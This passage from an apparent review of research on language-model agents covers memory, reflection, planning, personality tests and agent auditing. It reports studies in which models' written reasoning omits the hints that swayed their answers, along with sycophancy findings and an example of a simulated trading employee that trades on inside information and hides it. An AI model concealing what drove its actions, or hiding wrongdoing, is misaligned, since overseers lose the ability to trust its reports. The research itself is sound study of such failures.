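The full history scored very poorly on LongMemEval, but that seems to depend on the model. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) ran the same test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The full history scored 0.666, the paper's own system 0.656 and the popular memory system Mem0 0.594. These are single runs, so the first two are effectively tied. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses concluding that, as context windows grow, the tests increasingly measure the language model rather than the memory design.

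MemoryAgentBench, a newer test, measures four abilities separately, including learning a new task from examples and working out which of two conflicting facts is current. No memory design scored best on all four. With Qwen3-32B, the graph memory that did best on LongMemEval scored 0.63 on learning from examples, while giving the model the full history scored 0.76. A design that stores short summaries and reopens the original pages when needed scored highest, at 0.85.

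### Searching a text file

An agent can also keep a complete record of what has happened and search it with *grep*, a command that prints every line of a file matching a given pattern. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) built such an agent, called GrepMem. When its context window fills up, the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary, but every message and tool output stays in a log. The model can search the log for a name or number, or count matching lines.

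Yang and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-9B separately with each of several memory designs. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers after training. MemGPT is an older design in which the model edits its own notes and can search an archive.

| Memory design | Exact values | Service logs | Research questions | Questions about an agent's past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, stop when full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 26.6 |
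| Summaries only | 13.9 | 6.6 | 38.1 | 45.2 |
| MemGPT-style | 99.9 | 50.0 | 39.9 | 45.4 |
| GrepMem | 97.4 | 95.3 | 46.9 | 46.1 |

The log helps most when somebody wants a detail that a summary would drop. If Greta kept a year of notes, a summary might include that plumbing parts sold well, but she would have to search the notes to count how many people asked for a pipe clamp in March. The log added less than a point in the last column of the table, where many questions are about causes and changes, which summaries preserve. GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries for that gain.

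GrepMem's final lead on research questions is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from the summary-only agent getting worse during training. Before training, that agent scored 45.2 and GrepMem, which improved with training, scored 40.9. Yang and colleagues' error bars don't cover variation between training runs, so another run might have gone differently.

They also limited every agent to a window of 32,768 tokens, so keeping everything in the window was bound to fail on inputs of up to 968,000 tokens. A current model with a million-token window could have read nearly all of these inputs whole, though at considerable expense. For anyone who can't afford that, few alternatives work better than a text file and a search command.

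### When memories get in the way

Most of these tests require the agent to answer a question. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) argues that an agent may be able to state the latest version of a fact but still fail to act on it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo got only 40–60% on MemoryArena, where the agent has to use what it learned from one part of a task to complete a later part.

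Huang and colleagues compared the two situations directly. On LoCoMo, retrieving twenty memories worked better than retrieving one. But retrieving more hurt performance on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores in which the agent could look up earlier attempts at similar chores. The best design lost about seven percentage points when it retrieved five entries instead of one, and two simpler designs did worse than the agent with no memory.

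A likely reason is that the answer to a LoCoMo question is in the retrieved text, whereas the right move in ALFWorld depends on the agent's current surroundings. Huang and colleagues measured the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt affects the output. As they added memories, attention shifted towards the memories in both tests. They measured this on a smaller model than the one whose performance fell, so the result is suggestive at best, but it is a reason to doubt Smallville's practice of adding memories until the prompt is full.

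A badly made memory can also be worse than none. *DAEDALUS* (2026) lets an agent explore a set of simulated apps, write itself advice, and then attempt tasks. The agent's success rate with no memory was 44.3%. Advice from a single long exploration lowered that rate. Advice from the complete method raised it by 6.9 points, or about twice that when a stronger model helped write the advice.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) gave ten models a scratchpad for long tasks and found that it helped none of them, harmed six and left four unaffected. Kimi K2.5 fell substantially, from 0.85 to 0.71 on the paper's scale, but two of the six lost only 0.03, the same as DeepSeek V3, which the paper counts as unaffected. A fairer summary would be that this scratchpad is rarely useful and sometimes harmful. That doesn't extend to memory in general, since *AgentSpec* (2026) found that memory considerably improved a simulated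 delivery agent when the memory held short, organised guidance for the next decision.

### Giving a persona a past

Few ablations deal with personality, but *MemoryForge* (2026) includes one. It writes a life history for each persona and tests how well the model stays in character. On a sample of 50 personas and 2,500 questions, removing the milestones, the events that shaped a character's identity, made the remaining memories less useful. The character's behaviour became less consistent and its speech less distinctive in style.

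Scores for avoiding toxic language sometimes rose when the researchers removed detail from the personas. They attribute this to blander characters, which is plausible because a grumpy persona without its grievances will probably be more polite. The life history would seem like a mistake if that score were the only measure.

### Reflection needs something to reflect on

"Reflection" means two things in these studies. In Smallville, the model draws a general conclusion from many memories. In most task agents, the model reviews its own answer or its last action.

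There is some evidence beyond Smallville that drawing conclusions from memories helps agents. In ALFWorld, the design that did best with Qwen3-32B judges past attempts and stores general strategies. Its agent completed 43 of 134 chores, while an agent with no memory completed 30 and one that retrieved raw records by keyword completed 29. But with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, the same design gained less than two percentage points over no memory.

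The case for reflection, in which a model checks its own work, is weaker. Reflection added 0.065 on GSM8K but almost nothing on HotpotQA, perhaps because a model can catch an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation but is likely to repeat a misremembered fact. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) also found that reflection contributed little to overall performance.

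Reflection works better when the criticism comes from the results of acting. *FISRF* (2026), a robot planner, reflects on the results of its attempts at chores. Removing lessons from past failures reduced its success rate by 6.3%, and removing guidance from a "mentor" reduced it by 12.6% and increased the resources used for reflection by 48.6%.

The kind of feedback matters as well. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) estimates the physical properties of a battery by proposing values, running a simulation and comparing the result with the target. Its average error was 3.33% with detailed feedback on how the result differed from the target, and 6.64% when the feedback was a single number.

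### Planning after models learned to reason

Many of today's models learn in training to reason at length before they answer, so a component that prompts them to reason adds much less.

*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) gives an unusually clean comparison, using a version of the game Battleship. One player is an ordinary program that tracks where the ships might be. It won 50% of its games. With explicit planning added, and still no language model, it won 74%. The researchers then had language models play without this structure:

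| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| Program that tracks the ships | 50.0% |
| The same program with planning | 74.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, not trained to reason | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, a larger reasoning model | 77.8% |

Llama 4 Scout never won, despite having 109 billion weights. GPT-5 mini did about as well as the program with planning, so trained reasoning had replaced the hand-built planning. There were only 54 games, so the difference between the two could be chance. The program needs no model calls, which is a good reason to keep it for a game with fixed rules.

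Planning prompts can still help models already trained for agent work. *DCAS* (2026) asked two such models to write a plan before starting, and both improved in two programs for running coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode. The paper suggests that a model trained inside one program learns that program's way of planning and works less well in another. Its solution is to train the model to plan in a way that carries over between programs.

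In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) argue that training won't be enough, because models often know the facts of a task but lose track of what has to happen first. In Minecraft, for example, a model may try to smelt a diamond instead of mining it with an iron pickaxe. A larger context window lets the model read more but doesn't make it follow the steps in order. Leung and colleagues propose storing the order in a graph, so that the program can check each action and a person can correct mistakes.

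They concede that reasoning models have partly closed this gap. They also admit a weakness in their method. A language model uses the game's documentation to build the graph that is supposed to prevent ordering errors, but the model is prone to those errors itself. Someone has to inspect the graph, though it is easier to inspect than the model's weights.

In Smallville, an agent's plan was partly the product of thinking ahead and partly a record of what the agent had decided to do. A model that reasons better still needs that record, because even the strongest model of 2026 might have Klaus eat lunch twice if the prompt left out the first lunch.

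### The Concordia contest

In 2024, Concordia's developers helped run a contest for agents built with the library. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion weights, and teams could change only the code around it. The organisers also limited the number of model calls per step.

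The agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar players in situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike, choosing a pub with friends, and negotiating an alliance between villages. The designers knew the kinds of situation in advance, but not the 14 scenarios in the final test, the other players, or the life history their agent would receive, so an agent needed components that would work for almost anyone.

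Most of them added little. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". In chess-style Elo ratings, the top entry had 1588 points and the baseline 1477, so the top entry would be expected to win about 65% of head-to-head comparisons with the baseline.

The order at the top also changed between rounds. The entry that led the first round finished last by Elo in the six-agent final, behind the baseline, though three other ranking methods put the baseline last. The winner had come fourth in the first round.

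An entry's name was a poor guide to its performance. Two entries had "loss aversion" in their titles, meaning people's tendency to dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. One came fifth and the other eighteenth, just below the baseline. Smith and colleagues found that the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, but the contest can't show which components produced that skill because the teams changed many things at once.

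In a survey after the contest, teams that rated their programming skills highly tended to finish higher, while teams that rated their game theory highly finished slightly lower, if anything. This is very weak evidence, since it rests on about twenty self-assessments, but it fits the idea that careful engineering matters more than the theory behind an agent.

Several contestants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so they had probably tuned their components to those scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text, which no arrangement of prompts could fix. A stronger model might have made better use of the same components, or made them unnecessary. The contest used only one model, so it didn't test either possibility.

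### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known reason to expect that stronger models won't need these components. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers made quick progress by building in their own understanding of the problem, but were later overtaken by general methods that could use more computing power. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in what they think they know about how minds work.

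This argument is easy to apply to agent components. Smallville's characters follow hand-written rules for when to reflect and how quickly their memories fade. On Sutton's account, a model with enough training would learn when to reflect and what to remember, and the hand-written rules would only limit it.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models need these components less. Models trained to reason already do much of what reasoning prompts were used for. *MAPLE* (2026) gives a phone-operating agent a "playbook" of lessons from experience, which helps smaller models. The playbook added little for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and sometimes made their results worse. The paper suggests that these models explore well by themselves and that strict rules hinder them. AgentSpec also found that good components let smaller models approach the performance of stronger ones.

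*AutoScaffold* (2026) shows that a model can absorb guidance through training. A larger model wrote guidance for a small one practising ALFWorld, and the researchers removed the guidance for the test. The small model outperformed one that had practised without any help. But a model can absorb bad guidance too. When the researchers used every suggestion without checking it first, the small model's success rate fell to 79.8%, 6.9 points below ordinary training.

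Models may even take over designing the components, though agents would still have them. *ReCreate* (2026) has one model rewrite another agent's prompts and tools after studying that agent's successes and failures, and suggests that the best models are close to matching human experts at this.

### What training can't supply

People add some components because the model does something badly, such as planning ahead, and others because it lacks a fact it couldn't possibly know, such as what the user said yesterday. Sutton's argument applies only to the first kind, which better training can make unnecessary. Better training can't teach a model about a conversation that happened after the training ended.

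In the battery experiment, the agent needed both a capable model and a record of its earlier attempts. With Qwen2.5-32B and the record, its error was 3.33%. Without the record, the error was 32.94%, because the model couldn't know which values it had already tried. With the record but a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, the error was 30.08%.

Agents have begun to learn, through reinforcement learning, to make the memory decisions that Smallville's programmers wrote as formulas, but they still use a store. Fan and Lan list Memory-R1 and AgeMem among the systems that do this. Memory-R1 trains a model to choose whether to add, update or delete an entry, or leave the store unchanged. AgeMem makes storing, retrieving and summarising actions that the agent can take at any time, and Fan and Lan place it at their highest level because it changes its memory policy according to results.

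In GrepMem, Yang and colleagues trained a model by rewarding its performance on whole tasks, without specifying what made a search good. Its accuracy on the service logs rose from 75.0% to 95.3%, but it still needed the log as much as it had before training.

A developer could instead train each new fact into the model's weights. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this in which a small set of extra weights learns from the agent's history. On LoCoMo with Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.399, against 0.683 for the graph and 0.487 for keyword search. On ALFWorld, it completed 29.9% of the chores, more than any design except the stored strategies, and barely increased the running time. These results suggest that weights are a better place for skills than for facts about past events, but the ALFWorld result isn't robust, because with the smaller Qwen model the method did worse than no memory on the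 same chores.

### Memory, persona and skills in files

Agents in everyday use in 2026 mostly keep this information in ordinary text files. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, describes its character, tone and limits in a file called SOUL.md. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts, and dated files hold daily notes. The program adds the persona from SOUL.md to the prompt at the start of a session, and the owner can edit the file.

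Similar files appear in research systems. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a Minecraft-playing agent that keeps its general knowledge in a file called GUIDE.md and stores past episodes separately, with images. When an action fails, the agent can look up episodes from around that time, check their images, and correct the guide.

Many agents also keep *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task, sometimes with programs to run. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a procedure for reorganising one type of web code. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill and loads the rest when a task needs it, so a large collection takes up little of the prompt.

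Badhe and colleagues argue convincingly that training may not absorb such skills, because the tools and company rules behind them change faster than anyone can retrain a model. Training might make a model excellent at writing web code, but it can't cover a release procedure that a firm changed this morning. The argument is much weaker for a skill that rarely changes and that many people need, and training may well make that skill's file redundant.

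Leaving information out of an agent's memory also creates extra work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that agents spent about 43% of their turns and 28% of their costs searching for files. In an experiment with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 42% of directory listings repeated one that the same model and program had already made in another session. Both agents could find the files, but they had no record of having found them before.

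## Whether a component does what its name says

A component can improve an agent's results without working as its name suggests. A "memory" might help only because extra text in the prompt leads the model to answer more carefully, and a "personality" might change a character's vocabulary but not her decisions. Researchers can use the psychologists' test for boxes, changing one component to see whether only the predicted behaviour changes. For example, deleting Mr Doyle's telephone call from Greta's notes should make her more likely to close the shop early, but no less fond of Tom.

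### Giving a language model a personality test

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models with two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44. Each statement went in a separate prompt, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The prompt also contained a short biography (working in an animal shelter, for example) and a rating scale. The researchers took the rating the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, instead of having it write one.

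A trait's score is the average rating of its statements, after reversing the ratings of statements that count against the trait. Suppose a model playing Greta rates "I am the life of the party" 4 out of 5 and "I don't talk a lot" 2 out of 5. The second rating becomes 6 − 2 = 4, so her extraversion score from these two statements is 4.

Serapio-García and colleagues prompted models to show a trait at one of nine levels by combining 104 adjectives with words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". A prompt for low extraversion might describe someone as very silent and very unenergetic. In 11 of the 12 models prompted this way, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

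They also checked the scores the way psychologists check a new test. The two questionnaires should agree, and their average correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o but about zero for the Llama 2 models without instruction tuning. The scores should also relate to other tests as they do in people, so an agreeable profile should score low on a questionnaire about aggression. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly passed.

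All of these checks compare answers to one questionnaire with answers to another. If the prompt describes a talkative person, and the statement is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", the model can get a high score by repeating its instructions. Rewording the statement doesn't help much, because language models handle synonyms easily. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that a model that answers consistently about agreeableness may not behave agreeably in other tasks. They did find that the personas affected the social media posts a model wrote, but this is still evidence about how a character talks.

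*FATE-5* (2026) notes that questionnaire scores can also vary with the wording and response format, and that models may have seen the questionnaires in training. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites experiments in which models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them.

Vezhnevets and colleagues planned to build on Serapio-García and colleagues' tests to check the traits of Concordia's characters. Questionnaires alone would show that a trait affected a character's answers, but not that it affected anything else the character did.

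### Comparing the answers with behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared the two directly. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the shorter Big Five questionnaire, another on self-control, and tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- To measure risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
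- To measure stereotyping, it matched names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- To measure honesty about its own knowledge, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice.
- To measure sycophancy, it judged a moral dilemma, then judged it again after reading that the user took the opposite view.

Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model, at 82%, was the only one clearly above chance.

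Han and colleagues then gave the models an agreeable persona, written in three ways, and tried to predict from the scores whether a model had received it. In one example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the questionnaire score for agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52, while the same increase in the sycophancy score multiplied them by 1.03. The effect on sycophancy was statistically significant in some versions but always small. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on the card game.

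The self-control persona wasn't selective either. It raised conscientiousness scores even more than self-control scores, which is understandable because the two traits overlap. But it also made the models describe themselves as less agreeable and less open, although without a persona both traits had been associated with higher self-control.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to change a character's decisions by adding a trait to her persona. They are less surprising given that broad traits only weakly predict particular actions in people too. An agreeable person might also think it rude to pretend to agree about a moral dilemma.

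### Asking about one behaviour at a time

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for each task. The questions came from Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which was used in the earlier example of Tom taking the bus to work. For the card game, for example, the model rated the statement that it intended to flip cards carefully. The table shows the correlations between the models' answers and their behaviour. The honesty row uses answers about attitudes, and the other rows use answers about intentions. For people, the correlation between intentions and behaviour is usually between 0.25 and 0.50.

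| Task | Questions and task in the same conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to the user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the first three tasks, the best Big Five trait never did better than 0.07, even in the same conversation, so the specific questions were a real improvement. But when the task follows the questionnaire in the same conversation, the model's answers are still in the prompt, and it may just be staying consistent with them. This seems to be what happened with sycophancy. Models described themselves fairly consistently from one conversation to another (0.59), but their behaviour in the two settings was unrelated (−0.02).

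Stereotyping, by contrast, hardly changed between conversations (0.98), which suggests that it comes from the weights. The negative correlations mean that a model produced more stereotyped associations when it had expressed a stronger intention to avoid them.

Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear link between answers and behaviour in separate conversations. The researchers tried to restore the link in the other nine models by giving them 30 detailed characters to play. The characters' descriptions of themselves became more stable in three-quarters of the cases, but none of the nine began to behave in line with those descriptions.

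For someone building Greta, the practical lesson is to put her intentions into the prompt used to make the decision. Saneei and Banerjee (2025) learned something similar by trial and error in *Constructing Agent Brains Using Large Language Modeling*. They gave a character called Alex an agreeableness of 0.1 out of 1, but Alex often remained pleasant. Adding a description of the trait didn't work. Alex became sceptical only after they added instructions on how a person with such a score should behave, and by then the "personality" was largely an instruction to disagree.

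Saneei and Banerjee also removed parts of their agents and ran three conversations with each version. Characters with only the Big Five scores kept their imaginative vocabulary but made vague plans. When the agents had only reflection, they asked each other useful questions, but in plain language that made them sound alike. Removing the text about beliefs, desires and intentions made no visible difference, though some of that analysis ran after the conversation had ended and couldn't have affected it. Saneei and Banerjee judged the conversations by reading them, so the results are useful mainly as a source of hypotheses.

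### Erasing one technique from an agent's memory

Memory has passed a much stricter test. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each copy ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for thirty hours without an assigned task. Every hour the software reset the island and started a new conversation, so an agent could preserve its experience only in files. One file recorded events, and another held knowledge and techniques.

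The agents built towers, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Nearly all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. Cloos and colleagues then gave them an hour to build as many five-cube towers as they could, on an island whose twelve cubes are enough for two.

The researchers then erased every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files and compared it with an intact copy, running each five times. The intact copy built six towers on average and the edited agent built two, which is what an agent without extra cubes should manage. The edited agent's scores on three other tasks didn't change, so this was the kind of selective loss that psychologists look for.

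Removing a memory can also improve performance. Another agent's file contained the false belief that it couldn't stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

Their third case was less clear-cut. Six agents had discovered that a cube goes much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the designers of the island hadn't known. Without its notes on this trick, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a cube onto the highest peak. However, it got more objects onto the peak in a different task, where it could climb up and place them. Cloos and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that it went back to this slower, more reliable method, but they hadn't predicted that it would.

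The researchers edited only three agents, which they chose themselves, and erased each item from both the "episodic" and "semantic" files at once. Their results therefore support calling the files a memory, but they don't show that the two files work as separate kinds of memory, as their names suggest. Testing that would require erasing an item from one file and leaving it in the other.

### Raw records and summaries

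Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tampered with the memories of four kinds of agent. Some memories were raw records, which list the steps of an earlier successful attempt. Others were summaries of general lessons that a model had drawn from several attempts. The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They emptied the summaries, garbled their details, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols such as "%$#&".

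On most tasks, emptying the agents' raw records or swapping them for irrelevant ones caused a large drop in success. Tampering with the summaries usually changed very little.

The raw records might have made the summaries unnecessary, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, an agent that keeps only summaries. Removing the summaries lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks tested. But replacing them with irrelevant advice or symbols had little effect, and sometimes helped slightly, so the benefit of the summaries apparently didn't come from their content.

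This wasn't just a weakness of small models. The pattern was the same in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, and in stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers found three likely causes:

- Many summaries were too vague or didn't fit the situation. When Qwen3-32B failed a shopping task with a summary but succeeded without one, the usual reason (79% of cases) was that the summary had distracted it from the user's request.
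- The model gave the summaries little weight. By a measure of how much each part of the prompt influenced the output, summaries scored low throughout the network, while the current task dominated its later layers.
- Some tasks didn't require experience. On 100 questions that involved combining facts, Qwen3-32B got 62 right with its memory intact and 63 to 65 after various kinds of tampering.

Success rates are an imperfect measure of whether an agent uses its memory, because the agent could take a different route and still succeed. It also seems harsh to call an agent unfaithful for ignoring a row of symbols. But the real summaries were hardly better than the symbols, and that result matters more than either objection.

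Eko's notes on the rock were also a kind of summary, but they were specific and contained facts absent from the model's weights. One agent's directions for climbing the highest peak had ten numbered steps, with coordinates. A capable model hardly needs, by contrast, the advice "Check the page carefully before you act." *REM* (2026) adds that form matters as well as content, because programming agents read the same stored experience much more completely when it followed the phases of the work.

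Smallville's reflections fall somewhere in between. They are general conclusions, but a statement that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification gives the model information it wouldn't otherwise have. A researcher could test whether the reflections affect his choices by leaving his observations alone and swapping his reflections with another character's. If he still preferred Maria's company to Wolfgang's, for the same reasons, his reflections did not cause that choice.

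### When the memory is wrong

If stored text controls behaviour, false text should mislead the agent. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an informal test in which the researchers altered an agent's notes during tasks it had otherwise completed successfully. When they changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the false plan to the end. When they made changes later, the agent often noticed, because by then the conversation contained evidence that contradicted them. The stored plan evidently guides the agent, at least until the conversation contains evidence to check it against.

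Plausible errors do more damage than obvious ones. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent that rewrites its text memory each night. The researchers corrupted 40% of the material by inserting random text or changing details. Among questions for which at least one correct copy of the answer remained, the agent answered 79% correctly after random text and 40% after changed details, compared with 75% with no corruption. In one run with random text, the model added 112 notes marking material as corrupted, although it hadn't been told to expect any, while with changed details it added one. These tests measured recall, so they don't show how the agent would have acted on the false details.

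Experience can also change how an agent works. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that had used a software service before stopped checking whether their old methods still worked. Labelling each memory with the version of the service it came from helped little because the agents didn't act on the label. The more tasks of a similar kind an agent had done, the more closely its first attempt followed them. The paper doesn't establish why, but this looks more like habit than consulting a record. A designer who adds a date to each of Greta's notes can't assume that she will be more cautious with the old ones.

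### What written reasoning leaves out

When a model writes out its reasoning before an answer, the text looks like an explanation of the answer. Researchers test whether it is one by planting a hint. They might ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the professor's opinion.

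A component often doesn't do what its name says. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was about 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) finds that the rate differs widely between families of models. In every family, the models were less likely to acknowledge hints that worked by social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, than hints that involved breaking a rule.

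*Lie to Me* also compares the reasoning a model writes before its answer with the answer the user sees. Models often acknowledged the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer, where several hardly ever mentioned it. In an agent with components, a program may save only the answer and pass it to the next call. If Tom's hopeful tone swayed Greta's second call and only the reasoning mentioned this, there would be no sign of it in the text passed to the third call or saved for a researcher to read.

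An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Writing out the steps of a sum helps a model get it right, even if the text omits something that influenced the answer.

### Auditing an agent by reading its components

Vezhnevets and colleagues propose auditing agents using the component texts that a Concordia program can save with each action. For each bad action, a person reads the texts and judges whether the action was reasonable given them. If it was unreasonable, the fault lies in the final model call, and the developers can use the example to retrain the model. If it was reasonable, the fault lies in the components, and the person edits them to find the source of the problem.

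Suppose Greta shuts the shop at a quarter to five and Mr Doyle finds it locked. If the texts in her last prompt don't mention him, closing was reasonable, and the error lies in the component that described her situation. If they do, the error lies in the last call. This audit gives the strongest evidence when the texts leave something out.

Reading the components' texts is a weaker check when they contain a good reason for the action. Suppose Mr Kowalski asks Greta for credit and she refuses. Her situation component has noted that he paid his last bill a week late, so a reader would find the refusal reasonable and might look no further. But the model may have been reacting to his name, just as the models in Han and colleagues' experiments associated names with good and bad qualities.

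The researcher can settle this by rerunning the last call, but not by reading. Suppose Greta refuses Mr Kowalski in 80 runs out of 100. She still refuses in 75 when the researcher deletes the late payment, but in only 30 when the researcher restores it and changes Mr Kowalski's name to Smith. In these invented results, the name matters far more than the late payment, although anyone would have given the payment as the reason. The researcher can repeat the procedure with the earlier calls that produced the components' texts.

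Researchers can return an agent to the same moment a hundred times, a great advantage over studying people. But they still have to think of changing the name, and if two causes are each enough to produce a refusal, removing just one will make no difference.

Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that an agent can act as if it were following a rule that exists only in the model's weights, not in any text. They compare this to people avoiding obscenity without being able to define it. They also concede that finding the faulty call doesn't explain what went wrong inside it. Their example is a simulated employee of a trading firm who trades on inside information and hides it. An audit might show that the agent had failed to retrieve its instruction not to break the law. If the instruction was in the prompt and the agent broke the law anyway, the audit would show only which call to investigate.

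### Character traits inside the network

Han and colleagues mention a way to control personality without going through the prompt, by changing the network's internal activity. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, a project with Anthropic, did this for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. At any layer of the network, the activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded it while the model answered questions under instructions to show a trait, and again under instructions to avoid it. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

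persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

With two numbers instead of thousands, the average activity might be (4, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The vector is the difference, (3, 0), because only the first number changes with the trait. Adding the vector to the activity while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The researchers can also measure how far the activity lies in that direction without changing it. Other researchers have used similar methods to give models whole personality profiles.

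Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that both prompts and further training can shift a model's activity along one of these directions. A character's personality therefore depends on the model's training as well as on her persona. Suppose, to simplify, that training has put a model at +3 on a scale of agreeableness, and that describing Greta as blunt moves it by −2. She ends up at +1, still fairly agreeable. In a model that starts at 0, the same persona would put her at −2 and make her rude.

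Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rate themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the same models did before that training. This may be why Alex stayed so pleasant and why Mei Lin was so formal with her husband. A researcher who replaces the language model in a simulation may therefore change every character's personality without editing any of the personas.

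A persona vector needs the same test as a persona, though. Because it comes from the model's written answers, an "agreeableness" vector might represent agreeable talk and have no effect on decisions. Researchers could add it to the network's activity and repeat the moral dilemmas and the card game. If the model then gave way to users more often but took the same risks with the cards, "agreeableness" would be an accurate name for the vector.

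## Whether agents built this way behave like people

An agent can behave like a person in at least three senses. Observers may find it believable, it may correctly predict what a particular person or group will do, or it may arrive at its behaviour the way people do. An agent can easily meet one standard and fail another. For example, an agent playing a shopkeeper might charm every customer and still close at hours no real shopkeeper keeps. A spreadsheet of past closing times could predict very well when real shopkeepers close without resembling a shopkeeper.

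Believability seems to be the easiest of these for a language model to achieve. In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation should score about 50%, so GPT-4.5 fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did. Park and colleagues' Smallville interviews also tested believability.

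### Simulating 1,052 real people

Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville study, later tested how well agents could predict the behavior of real people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated each of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer first spoke with each person for about two hours, starting with their life story. The questions came from the American Voices Project, whose researchers had no part in the study, so nobody could have tailored them to the later tests.

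The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and a Big Five questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate someone, the program puts their interview transcript into a prompt with up to four questions, and the model predicts the answers. The first version, from 2024, had more components. GPT-4o wrote reflections on the transcript as each of four experts (a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer). The program picked the expert best suited to each question, and GPT-4o reasoned about every possible answer before choosing one.

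The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and drops the experts and the prescribed reasoning steps. It matches 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of the survey answers, depending on the information in the prompt. The model and the design changed together, so we can't tell whether the experts would still have helped. But the stronger model evidently does well without them, as long as it has a record of the person.

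The next table gives the revised results. "Demographics" means age, gender, race, ideology and party. The games column shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Information in the prompt | Survey answers matched | Big Five correlation | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
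| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
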